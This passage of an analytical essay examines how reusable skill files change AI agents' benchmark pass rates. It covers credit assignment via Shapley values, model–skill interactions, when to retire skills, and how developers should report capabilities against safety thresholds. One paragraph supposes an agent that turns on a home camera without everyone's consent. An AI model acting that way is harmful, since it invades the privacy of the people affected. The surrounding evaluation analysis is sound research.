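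That may be all a customer needs. The experiment imitates a company that pays for a strong model to work out a job once and a cheap model to repeat it, so testing on the same tasks is appropriate. The results are much weaker evidence that Luna learned a method it could use on other tasks.

A stronger model doesn't always write better skills. In *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B worked through ALFWorld tasks while a second model, the curator, maintained a collection of skills based on Qwen3-8B's attempts, so each skill came from earlier tasks, not the current one.

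| Who kept the skills | Qwen3-8B's success rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% |
| Another copy of Qwen3-8B | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to keep skills | 61.2% |

The first three results are close together, given that repeated runs varied by one to four points. The trained curator is clearly ahead. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on separate tasks, rewarding it mainly when its skills helped the small model succeed at later, related tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model than the curator, but it had no feedback on what the small model could use. It was also summarising the small model's attempts, whereas Opus 5.5 drew its skills from its own solutions.

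### Who gets the credit?

The case for treating a stronger model's skill as outside help is straightforward. Luna passed 13.1% of the tasks by itself and 21.6% with procedures that came from Opus 5.5's training and work. If a human consultant had written those procedures, nobody would credit Luna with the improvement.

Luna had to understand the skill and carry it out, but a model has to do the same with a skill written by a human expert, so that doesn't set this case apart. A better objection is that Luna might have found the same procedures by practising, in which case the teacher only saved it time. Luna did gain 15.2 points from its own practice on SkillsBench, but that was another benchmark, with a higher reasoning setting and access to the checkers. To test the objection, one model would have to try the same tasks with skills from its own practice and with skills from a teacher, and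 nobody seems to have done this.

Credit is harder to assign when a skill comes from a model's own practice. The argument for crediting the model is that no other model contributed. If the same practice had changed the weights through further training, people would say the model had improved, so it seems arbitrary to withhold credit because the lesson ended up in a text file. Chalef and colleagues found that on ALFWorld, skills from a small model's own runs gave a gain similar to or larger than the one earlier work reports for repeatedly training a model on its own runs.

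Part of the argument against is that the benefit comes from the file. Without its folder, Luna falls back to 45.5%, while a copy of Luna that never practised gets the full benefit of the folder at once. That copy is in the same position as someone who downloads a stranger's skill. A developer could also give the folder to a different model, which isn't possible with a lesson stored in the weights.

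The more serious argument is that much of the know-how entered through the feedback. In *Skill∞* the model read the checkers and reference solutions for its training tasks, which the benchmark's creators had written. In the 3D-scene example, the rule that turned failure into success came from their code, and the model found it, understood it and turned it into a script. Results also improved with the amount of outside information. Models that wrote skills before trying the task gained nothing. When Liu and colleagues let agents rewrite skills after an attempt without access to the checker, the results were mixed. The large gains came when the model could read the checker and the solution. These experiments differ in too many other ways to prove the argument, but the pattern fits it.

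Credit for a skill should probably depend on what its author could see while writing it, rather than on who typed the file. If a model practises with no more feedback than it would get in ordinary use, the resulting skill seems a fair part of what that model can do, given the time and tokens to practise. (Tao and colleagues used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, most of them cached.) If it practises with an answer key, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the key. Researchers could measure how much by repeating the practice with the reference solutions hidden, and again with only a pass or fail after each attempt.

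The same reasoning applies to the human skills, because the people who wrote them often wrote the tasks too and presumably knew what the checker would accept. Information from the same answer keys may have raised both the 56.4% for human skills and the 60.7% for practised ones.

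## How can a gain be divided between the model and the skill?

A skill's gain depends partly on the model that uses it, as the wide range of gains in SkillsBench showed. An experiment can measure how much skills add to a particular model, and how much a better model adds with or without them. But when these amounts depend on each other, the data don't determine what share of the combined gain comes from the skills and what share from the model, so quoting a single share requires choosing a rule for dividing the credit.

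### Four pass rates

The smallest useful experiment runs two models in the same harness, each with and without skills. The "weaker" model is just the one with the lower pass rate without skills.

| | No skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | a | b |
| Stronger model | c | d |

Three kinds of quantity come out of the table:

- the skills' gain = b − a for the weaker model, and d − c for the stronger one
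- the model's gain = c − a without skills, and d − b with them
- the interaction = (d − c) − (b − a)

The interaction is how much more the skills add to the stronger model than to the weaker one. The same expression can be rearranged as (d − b) − (c − a), which is how much more switching to the stronger model adds with the skills installed than without them. Because the two amounts are always equal, pass rates can't show whether the stronger model is better at using skills or the skills are better at drawing out the stronger model's abilities.

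Switching models and installing the skills together raise the pass rate from a to d, a gain of d − a. If the interaction is zero, the order of the two changes doesn't affect how much each one adds. Otherwise, the credit for each change depends on which came first.

The usual way to settle this is to average over the orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, and the result is called the *Shapley value*. Each member gets the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could have joined. With two members there are only two orders:

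- skills' credit = ½ × [(b − a) + (d − c)]
- model's credit = ½ × [(c − a) + (d − b)]

The two credits always add up to d − a. The model's credit here is for replacing the weaker model with the stronger one, because neither arm runs without a model.

### Three pairs of models

Li and colleagues ran 15 models in OpenHands, so those models can be paired without changing the harness. The results differ greatly across the three pairs below.

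| Model | No skills | Curated skills | Skills' gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |

The skills add 16.8 points to MiniMax M2.7 and 15.8 to GPT-5.5, an interaction of −1.0 points, so the gains from the skills and the model are nearly additive. Switching from M2.7 to GPT-5.5 adds 33.4 points without skills and 32.4 with them. GPT-5.5 with skills scores 49.2 points higher than M2.7 without them. About a third of that gain comes from the skills and two-thirds from the better model, whichever change is counted first.

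The skills add 4.1 points to Flash Lite and 25.7 to GLM 5.1, an interaction of 21.6 points. Adding the skills and switching from Flash Lite to GLM 5.1 gains 42.4 points in total, and how that gain is divided depends on the order. If the skills come first, they add 4.1 points and the switch adds 38.3. If the switch comes first, it adds 16.7 points and the skills add 25.7. The Shapley value averages the two orders, crediting 14.9 points to the skills and 27.5 to the model. Because it is an average, the 14.9 points is not the gain from adding the skills to either model.

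The skills reverse the ranking of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini led by 14.2 points without skills and trailed by 1.9 with them. The interaction is −16.1, and averaging attributes about 15 points to the skills and 6 to the model. Switching from DeepSeek to Gemini was a large improvement for agents without skills and no improvement for agents with them, so a developer who saw only the 6 would wrongly think the switch was a modest improvement.

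The skills' average credit, or Shapley value, is 16.3, 14.9 and about 15.2 points for the three pairs. These values are nearly identical, although in one pair the model doesn't affect the skills' gain, in another the skills need the better model, and in the third they mostly help the weaker one.

Some of this is noise. If each model's per-task gains have a standard deviation of 0.30, as assumed earlier, and the two models' gains vary independently, the interval on an interaction over 87 tasks is about ±8.9 points. The interactions of 21.6 and −16.1 are well outside that interval. The −1.0 is well inside it, so the experiment did not detect an interaction between the skills and that pair of models, but it can't rule out one of several points. Detecting a 5-point interaction with 80% power would take about 560 tasks, twice as many as detecting a single model's gain of the same size.

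DeepSeek's lead of 1.9 points is also too small to be reliable. GLM 5.1 is a clearer case. It trailed Gemini 3.5 Flash by 8.4 points without skills and led it by 10.2 with them. Skills reverse the order in 21 of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 models. Many of those pairs were close without skills, so a rerun would probably reverse a somewhat different set.

Whether gains "add up" also depends on the measure. The skills raised the pass rates of M2.7 and GPT-5.5 by almost the same number of points, but they eliminated 20.5% of M2.7's failures and 32.6% of GPT-5.5's. By this second measure, called normalised gain, the skills helped the stronger model more. A reversal is more robust because it holds under any measure that ranks higher pass rates above lower ones.

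Two configurations can have the same average gain from skills even when their gains on individual tasks differ widely, because the differences can cancel out. Cheng and colleagues ran SkillsBench in nine configurations and found that on 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and not others.

### When neither the model nor the skill is enough

The averaging rule matters most when success requires both the model and the skill. In *SkillCenter*'s test with invented rules, GPT-5 mini passed none of the tasks without the skill that explained the rule and all of them with it. The skill can't pass any tasks without a model either.

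| | No model | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0% | 0% |
| Right skill | 0% | 100% |

If the model and the skill each add nothing alone but add 100 points together, whichever is added second gets credit for all 100 points. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so it credits each with 50 points.

The split would be 50/50 for any model and any skill that succeed only together, whether the skill is one line or a long manual, so it doesn't show that the model contributed half of the success. The experiment's four numbers in the table fit a split of 0/100 or 100/0 equally well.

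The even split comes from symmetry, one of four conditions that together single out the Shapley value. Symmetry requires two members to get equal credit if they add the same amount to every combination of the others. Here, the model and the skill each add 0 alone and 100 when combined with the other, so they must get equal credit. Since the credits must also add up to the total of 100, each gets 50. Symmetry is a reasonable principle for partners dividing a profit, but it isn't evidence about how an agent succeeded.

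Other rules are possible. Robert Weber generalised Shapley's method in 1988 by allowing some orders to count more than others. If the order in which the skill comes first has weight *w*, then

skill's credit = *w* × (its gain when it comes first) + (1 − *w*) × (its gain when it comes second)

For the invented rules this is (1 − *w*) × 100, which can be any number from 0 to 100. Some decisions call for a particular *w* rather than the average. A company that already uses GPT-5 mini and is deciding whether to buy the skill should set *w* to 0, and one that already has the skill and is choosing a model should set it to 1.

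The model's credit also depends on how many parts we count, even when the agent and its results stay the same. Suppose the skill consists of written instructions and a script, and the agent fails if either is missing. If we count these as two parts, the agent has three necessary parts and each gets a third of the credit, so the model's credit drops from 50 to 33 points. Counting the harness as a fourth part lowers it to 25.

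Finally, the credit skills get depends on the starting point. GLM 5.1 passes 58.4% of SkillsBench tasks with skills. The skills get 14.9 points of credit for that result if the starting point is Flash Lite without skills, and 21.3 if it is M2.7 without skills. If the starting point is no model, they get 12.9 points, half of GLM's gain from skills, because skills add nothing without a model.

A report can avoid most of these problems by giving all four pass rates and the interaction. *MedicalHarness* uses a version of this approach for its larger table of models and harnesses. The model effect is a model's average score minus the overall average, and the harness effect is calculated the same way. The interaction is what remains of each pair's score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. For Flash Lite and GLM 5.1, the method gives an average skill effect of 14.9 points. This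 equals the Shapley value because, with two factors, both methods average the same two gains. Unlike the Shapley value, the method also gives the 21.6-point interaction.

The paper's harness share, described earlier, involves the same choice because it includes the whole interaction. If we calculated a share for skills the same way, they would account for 31% of the variation among the four pass rates for Flash Lite and GLM 5.1, compared with 20% without the interaction.

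### Shapley values for the parts of an agent

Researchers have mostly used Shapley values to compare an agent's parts, not to divide credit between a model and its skills. An early example, *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), replaces an agent's default planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules with test versions in every combination. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates how much each tool an agent can call contributes. Because *n* tools have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten tools, it uses a random sample of the orders in which tools can be added.

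*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with questions that require several facts from different documents. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The Shapley values were +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection (in which the model evaluates its own work after each step), −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning.

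Reflection can change an agent's score even though its Shapley value is only +0.004. Adding it to an agent that already had tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repetitions. With the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, adding reflection to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, although Liu ran that comparison only once. A developer deciding whether to add reflection needs the result for an agent like their own, but the Shapley value averages that result with results for agents that nobody would build, such as one with reflection but no tools.

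Liu also found that a statistical model with one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 combinations, which suggests the interactions are small. But combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, so tool use alone probably explains much of that fit. The components were mostly short prompts and the language models were small or old, so the numbers may not apply to current agents.

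Two studies from August 2026 divide a skill's gain among its own parts, with the model held fixed. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the SkillsBench team) addresses a problem with measuring each part's value by deleting one part at a time. If a skill gives the same instruction twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both look worthless. If two instructions work only together, deleting either one loses the whole gain, so each gets credit for all of it. In tests with GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks, the effects of single deletions added up to between −10 and 4.4 times the real gain from the skill's content. The credits assigned by the paper's version of the Shapley value added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the gain.

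Shapley values add up to the total by definition, so that result shows only that sampling a limited number of orders gave accurate sums, not that each part got the right share. Better evidence comes from skills in which the team planted a redundant pair, a complementary pair, a harmful part and a useless one, and the method identified all of them.

The method counts orders in which the skill still makes sense as each part is added, because deleting a script while keeping the instruction to run it would only show that a broken skill works badly. It doesn't weight these orders equally. If a skill has three parts, x, y and z, and y needs x, the valid orders are xyz, xzy and zxy. The sampling procedure picks zxy half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The team acknowledges that a different procedure would give different values, and treats the choice of procedure as part of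 how the values are defined.

The number of agent runs required is another limit. A full calculation for a skill with 50 parts, using 40 tasks and only 10 orderings of the parts, would take 40,800 runs. That includes running each version twice, once with the missing parts deleted and once with neutral filler of the same length in their place, to separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of its length. Testing fewer tasks per ordering and stopping early reduce the number of runs more than tenfold.

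In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact value of each step in three SkillsBench skills. The skills had 9 to 11 steps each, so this meant testing 512 to 2,048 versions of each skill. In a factory-scheduling skill, the instruction to consider another machine only when keeping the original one would delay a job too much had a high value (0.116). In a Word-document skill, a sentence explaining why a formatting problem occurs had a slightly negative value (−0.019). The researchers conclude that useful steps connect a condition to a decision, while background facts add little.

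The pattern is plausible, but each version ran on only three task instances, so a value of −0.019 could easily be noise. The researchers checked the ranking by removing the top steps, and the average success rate fell. But that average came from the same runs that produced the ranking, so the test isn't independent. They also point out that when each step in a workflow needs the one before, removing any step can make the whole workflow fail. A large value then shows only that the step is necessary, which is the same problem as with the model and the invented rules.

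### Do stronger models gain less?

Across the 18 configurations in SkillsBench, the gain from curated skills has almost no correlation (−0.03) with the no-skill pass rate. The correlation falls to −0.33 without Flash Lite, a very weak model that gained very little. When the configurations are grouped by no-skill pass rate, the middle groups gain at most slightly more than the others. Stronger models might gain less from skills because they already know more of what the skills say, or more because they follow instructions better.

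| Configurations, by no-skill pass rate | Range of no-skill pass rates | Average curated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest six | 16.0% to 29.7% | 17.2 |
| Middle six | 29.9% to 36.0% | 19.2 |
| Highest six | 41.1% to 51.5% | 13.4 |

Even the weak negative correlation is suspect. A model that does badly by chance in its no-skill runs gets both a lower baseline and a larger gain, which makes the correlation more negative even if the model's strength has no effect. With normalised gain, the correlation is positive, at +0.32 across all 18 configurations and about +0.10 without Flash Lite.

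Results from other studies differ on whether stronger or weaker models gain more from skills. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gained 3.5 to 8.4 points more than the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B in each of three harnesses. In one harness, its lead grew from 10.7 points without skills to 19.2 with them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), the smaller models in a family generally gained more than the larger ones. For example, GPT-5.4 nano gained more than GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku and Sonnet gained more than Opus. Most of the improvement in that study was in following the skill's instructions, including its author's preferred way of doing the job. A larger model may already do the job well in its own way and gain little on that kind of score.

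The scoring rule can also affect which models gain most from a skill within a single study. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) scored the same tasks with partial credit and with a strict rule that requires every condition to be met. Every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points with partial credit, but models with higher baselines gained more under the strict rule. One explanation is that a skill helps most models complete part of a task, but only the stronger ones then complete the rest. SkillsBench normally requires every test to pass, so it probably favors stronger models in the same way.

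Harnesses show a similar pattern. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less across seven harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). The average score of the top model, GPT Sol, hardly changed between harnesses, but its share of full marks still varied by 9.1 points.

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare models of different strengths. The researchers ran seven models on 607 tasks from SkillsBench and two other benchmarks, and placed each skill directly in the model's context so that no model could overlook it. They grouped the models by no-skill score as weak (such as Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model), moderate or frontier (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5). Across all 607 tasks, skills raised every model's score a little, with no clear pattern by strength.

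They then selected 103 tasks they call skill-sensitive. On these, the frontier models gained 29.2 points on average and the weak ones 1.2. Luna gained 31.1 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 8.8. These are the paper's headline numbers, but the selection produced much of the gap. In most cases, a task qualified if the frontier models gained at least 10 points and at least 10 points more than the weak ones. Any set of noisy results would contain some tasks like that, and together they would show the same gap. The researchers could estimate the real gap by choosing the tasks using half of the runs and measuring the gains on the other half.

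In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on those tasks, the model broke a requirement written in the skill, so missing information was usually not the cause. The weak models stopped after one or two commands, treated the skill's examples as the task, or completed only some of the requirements.

The weak models could use more of the know-how when the skills were written differently. When Kimi K3, a much stronger model, rewrote the skills for them, their average score rose from 0.294 to 0.387, and Gemma's rose from 0.029 to 0.170. Kimi K3 saw the task and the original skill but no record of the weak models' attempts. The rewritten skills started with the task, separated it from the examples and included a way to tell when each requirement was met. Some of the interaction between model and skill was therefore due to how the skill was written, and a different author could have reduced it. Even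 with the rewritten skills, weak models still edited a script without rerunning it, including when the skill told them to rerun it.

For a given skill and task, the gain probably rises and then falls as models improve. A very weak model can't carry out the instructions, a middling one succeeds because of them, and a very strong one no longer needs them. A benchmark average combines tasks at all these stages, which may be why the overall relationship between model strength and gain is so weak.

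### What happens to a skill when models improve

Few comparisons between generations of models exist, and their results are mixed. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 gained less from the SkillsBench skills than Opus 4.7 did (8.4 points against 11.1), while MiniMax M3 gained more than M2.7 (23.3 against 16.8). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

*FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of investment-management tasks, shows a much larger drop. Skills raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.405 but the newer GPT-5.4's by only 0.091. GPT-5.4 still had room to improve, since no model scored above 0.534 without skills. It may have gained less because it already knew some of the calculations in the skills or because it followed the skills less closely. Two other models gained nothing for reasons unrelated to financial knowledge. Phi-4 ran out of turns on nearly every task, and Grok 4 often produced output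 in the wrong format.

Differences between models other than age also affect these gains. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a skill for spreadsheet work from records of GPT-5.4's attempts. That skill added 1.8 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and 9.5 to Qwen3.5-35B's.

A skill can also lose its value while a single model is in training. *SkillForge* (2026) trains a model while maintaining its library of skills, and removes skills whose "fitness" score falls too low. The removed skills had peaked at an average of 0.67 before dropping by 0.28, and the system had once classed 57.2% of them as stable. For the starting library, fitness is the model's success rate when it uses the skill, without a paired comparison to runs without the skill. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that the model no longer needed the skill. The model might have started using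 it on harder tasks, or the skill might have begun to hurt its performance.

No developer seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of a skill or custom toolkit that it dropped because a newer model made it unnecessary. The closest research is *Beyond Gain* (2026), which examines how a registry should decide when to retire a skill. A gain of zero isn't enough to justify retirement. A model that passes 95% of the relevant tasks with and without the skill no longer needs it, but a model that passes 5% both times still needs help that the skill doesn't provide. *Beyond Gain* therefore bases the decision on the pass rate without the skill, after checking that the measurement is valid. Retiring skills from SkillsBench this way caused no detectable loss. The paper also recommends deciding separately for each model, since a cheaper model may still need a skill that GPT-5.5 no longer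 does.

Some parts of a skill can matter even when the pass rate without the skill is high. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) describes a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera. One part explains the device's commands, which a newer model may already know. Another part requires consent from everyone affected before the camera is turned on. If everyone has consented in all the test tasks, a model that knows the commands will pass without the skill, and the skill's gain will be zero. But these tasks don't test whether the model would turn on the camera without consent.

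## What can be said about the model before it is released?

A developer who has run a model with and without skills can make several true statements about it before release, but each one needs results from the matching test condition. If someone says only that a model can do half of a set of tasks, we don't know whether it had a shell, skills chosen by a person, or nothing at all. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats such a claim as a claim about one test configuration.

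### Which arm supports which claim

The figures below are Claude Opus 4.6's pass rates in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, which removed the agent's help in stages.

| Claim | Arm that supports it | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this with no help at all | Bare-model | Not run |
| The model can do this with its ordinary tools | No-skill | 35.4% |
| The model can do this with public skills it finds itself | Registry, curated skills removed | 38.4% |
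| The model can do this with a named set of skills | Curated | 51.2% |

A bare model's test results are weak evidence of how a product built on it will perform. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) scores models without tools and states that the results describe base models, not deployed agents, whose memory, planning modules and tools can make up for a model's weaknesses.

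No single arm covers everything that users might add. The registry arm is the closest match to "whatever the public can supply", but it probably understates the gain, because it measures what one agent found in a fixed copy of a collection. A person could search more patiently, combine several skills, or write a new one a month after the release. GPT-5.5 kept a larger share of its curated gain when Cheng and colleagues searched on its behalf than Claude did when it searched for itself, although the models and tasks differ.

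Even with the right arm, a pass rate can't be interpreted without some details. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, borrows a list from clinical trials, in which researchers state the patients, the treatment, the outcome, the summary statistic and how they handled events such as a patient not taking the drug. For Claude's 51.2%, the 84 tasks correspond to the patients, the treatment is a set of curated skills installed in Claude Code, and the outcome is whether the checker accepts the result. The summary statistic is the average over three runs of each task. Claude opened no skill in about 38% of the runs, the equivalent of a patient not taking the drug, and those runs count towards the average. The figure therefore measures how Claude performs with the skills available, whether or not it uses them.

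Zhang also separates the effect of adding a skill from the question of how best to use a fixed budget. He cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gain from augmenting an agent as it worked could disappear when the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed view of each page. If a few extra steps would take a model past a safety threshold, a developer who tests only skills would miss that risk.

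### The same model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer decides that any model passing at least 50% of these tasks needs extra safeguards before release. Claude passes 35.4% with its ordinary tools, 38.4% when it searches public skills, and 51.2% with curated skills, so it would need the safeguards only in the last case.

The curated result, 51.2% of 252 runs, is only three runs above half. If scores on individual tasks have the standard deviation of 0.42 used earlier, a pass rate on 84 tasks has an interval of about ±9 points. The intervals for the no-skill and registry results reach only about 44% and 47%, so both stay below the 50% threshold. The curated interval runs from 42% to 60%, so we can't tell from this experiment which side of the threshold Claude is on with those skills, and a cautious developer would add the safeguards anyway.

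The tasks are ordinary work, such as counting flood days and building pivot tables, so the results don't show that Claude is dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. We can't infer how much a skill would add to a task that could cause such harm from how much an agent gains from a skill for recalculating a spreadsheet. The gain could be smaller because nobody has published a good skill for the task, or larger because the task was less common in the model's training data.

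### Should a developer report the best arm?

People who test models for dangerous capabilities generally want to know the most a model can do. Determined users won't stop at the default setup, so a developer who reports 35.4% could be reassuring the public with a score that users will soon beat. *Frontier Lag* cites the "evals gap" described by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed once testers provide them.

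In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for best-case testing. Their group includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They argue that something an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and that a best-case test gives institutions time to prepare. Measuring average performance requires large samples, but a few well-resourced attempts can show what is possible.

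In their own test, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a person, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000. Development took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Kapoor and colleagues concede two weaknesses that also apply to curated skills. A single success shows that something is possible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go. When people help an agent past obstacles, it is also hard to tell how much of the achievement is the agent's. The researchers recommend documenting every intervention and, where possible, reporting success rates for a given budget or number of attempts.

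The main objection to best-arm reporting is that the score partly depends on who set up the test. If SkillsBench's skills are as closely tailored to its tasks as Liu and colleagues say, a developer who reports 51.2% is reporting how well the model does with help from someone who knew what the tasks required.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games described earlier, provides good evidence for this objection. When it launched in March 2026, the organisers excluded harnesses built specially for the games from the official leaderboard, because they wanted to measure the models and not the ingenuity of the people building the harnesses. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

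Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models could do this design work themselves. Each model wrote a harness, used it to play five development games, and revised the code twice. The models improved more on those five games than on games they hadn't practised on. Reported scores for human-steered systems are already at the ceiling on the public games. Some of their advantage over the model-written harnesses probably comes from the know-how of the people who steered them, but those people could also have studied the public games, which would inflate the scores.

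The result also supports the other side. If a model can reach the ceiling with a harness that a person designed, anyone who can build such a harness can get the model to play that well. Liu and colleagues make a similar concession when they describe their arm with forced loading as an upper bound on what curated skills can do, which is what a safety evaluator wants to know.

Picking the best setup also tends to overstate its pass rate. Suppose a developer tests six equally good setups, and chance gives each pass rate a standard deviation of 2.1 points, as in the earlier estimate for 252 runs. The highest of the six will on average be about 2.7 points above the true rate. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which estimates the best performance available from 21 models at each level of cost, corrects for this kind of overestimation. The simplest remedy is to choose the setup on one batch of runs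 and report its score on a new batch.

Users could also get better results than the best tested arm. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave agents larger token budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, but used a single simple harness. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might do better.

The best-scoring arm seems right for decisions about possible harm, because underestimating a model's danger is usually worse than overestimating it. The developer should say who chose the skills, how long it took them and whether they had seen the test tasks. If a skill contains the answer to a test task, the result shows only what a user who already has the answer could do. The no-skill arm, run in a common harness, is a better guide to the model itself or to how two models compare.

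OpenAI prefers to compare models using the settings that developers use in their own products. This matches what most customers get, but it favours companies that have tuned their products carefully and leaves out users who build something else.

### Allowing for what users will add later

A developer can't test skills that nobody has written yet, so it has to leave some margin for what they might add. Researchers were trying to estimate that margin before skills existed.

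Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. These included teaching it to use tools, giving it worked examples, and having it generate many solutions and pick one. Since the techniques had been tested on different benchmarks, the researchers converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*:

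1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing power *C*, and measure its score with the technique.
2. Estimate the amount *C′* that it would take to train a model that gets the same score without the technique.
3. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′* ÷ *C*.

For example, Toolformer had 6.7 billion parameters and had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They suggested leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a level of capability below the one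 considered hazardous.

They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any individual estimate. The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. One method of training models on human preferences improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language tasks. For skills, the measure can fail completely. *SkillCenter*'s invented rules appeared only in the skills, so no amount of general training would have taught them to a model, and the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite.

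METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured the effect of such improvements by running versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and question answering. With the same basic harness, the raw pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded 30% of the time. METR then gave the agent better tools and prompts, and had it generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a separately trained model rated highest. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

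METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model much after competent training for this kind of work, but it still expected substantial room for improvement. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 with full access to the weights, and it hadn't chosen the tasks for being dangerous. OpenAI had presumably put more effort into ordinary tasks than dangerous ones, so performance on dangerous tasks might be easier to improve.

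Two years later, METR (2026) checked whether the companies' own harnesses would give higher scores than its general-purpose ones. It measured the length of software task that a model completes half of the time, and estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple harness in about half of the bootstrap samples (50.7%). GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5% of them. Claude Code and Codex are designed for working with a person, and GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, although no user was present.

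The two METR studies suggest that a small margin is enough, but neither tested skills. Skills can supply information the model lacks, whereas a new harness mostly changes how the model uses what it has. Harnesses can still matter a great deal, and a few months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes as safe. Suppose the developer with the 50% threshold has run only the no-skill arm, where Claude scored 35.4%. Adding the 8 points from METR's 2024 study gives 43.4%, and the model passes. Adding the average gain of 16.6 points from SkillsBench gives 52.0%, and it doesn't. Individual models on SkillsBench gained between 4.1 and 25.7 points, so a margin that suits one model could be much too small for another.

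### What withholding a model would achieve

A developer worried about a result can delay the model, restrict who uses it, or try to get a dangerous skill taken down. Which of these would help depends on how much of the know-how is in the model and how much is in the skill. The pass rates below are invented.

| Where the know-how is | This model, no skill | This model, with the skill | Best other available model, with the skill | Withholding this model | Removing the skill |
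|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the model | 60% | 65% | 30% | Helps a lot | Changes little |
| Mostly in the skill | 20% | 65% | 60% | Changes little | Helps a lot |
| Both are necessary | 20% | 65% | 25% | Helps a lot | Helps a lot |

All three models pass 65% of the tasks with the curated skill, so a report that gave only that pass rate would make them look the same. A single share of the credit, such as a Shapley value, wouldn't be enough to choose between the actions either, because the choice also depends on what other models can do with the skill.

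An agent's ability to do a task can realistically come mostly from the skill. In *SkillCenter*'s test, all four models, from three companies, could usually apply the invented rules with the right skill and never without it. If those rules had been dangerous, withholding one of the four models would have achieved almost nothing.

Removing the skill would be better there, but it's hard to do. Li and colleagues counted roughly two million public skills, and nobody controls all the places that host them. Anyone can also copy or reword a text file. Badhe and colleagues point out that people can revise a skill without changing the model's weights. For the same reason, a developer can't remove a skill by retraining its model. A developer that hosts its own model could have it refuse to follow a dangerous skill, but users could take the skill to a model that doesn't refuse.

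Davidson and colleagues raised a version of this problem in 2023. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can afford to improve one. Skills lower the cost of improvement further because writing them requires no model training.

### A person with the skill and no model

The experiments don't compare people using the skill alone with people using the skill and the model, which matters for all of these decisions. SKILL.md is written in plain language, so a person can follow it without any AI. If people do nearly as well with the skill alone, releasing the model adds little.

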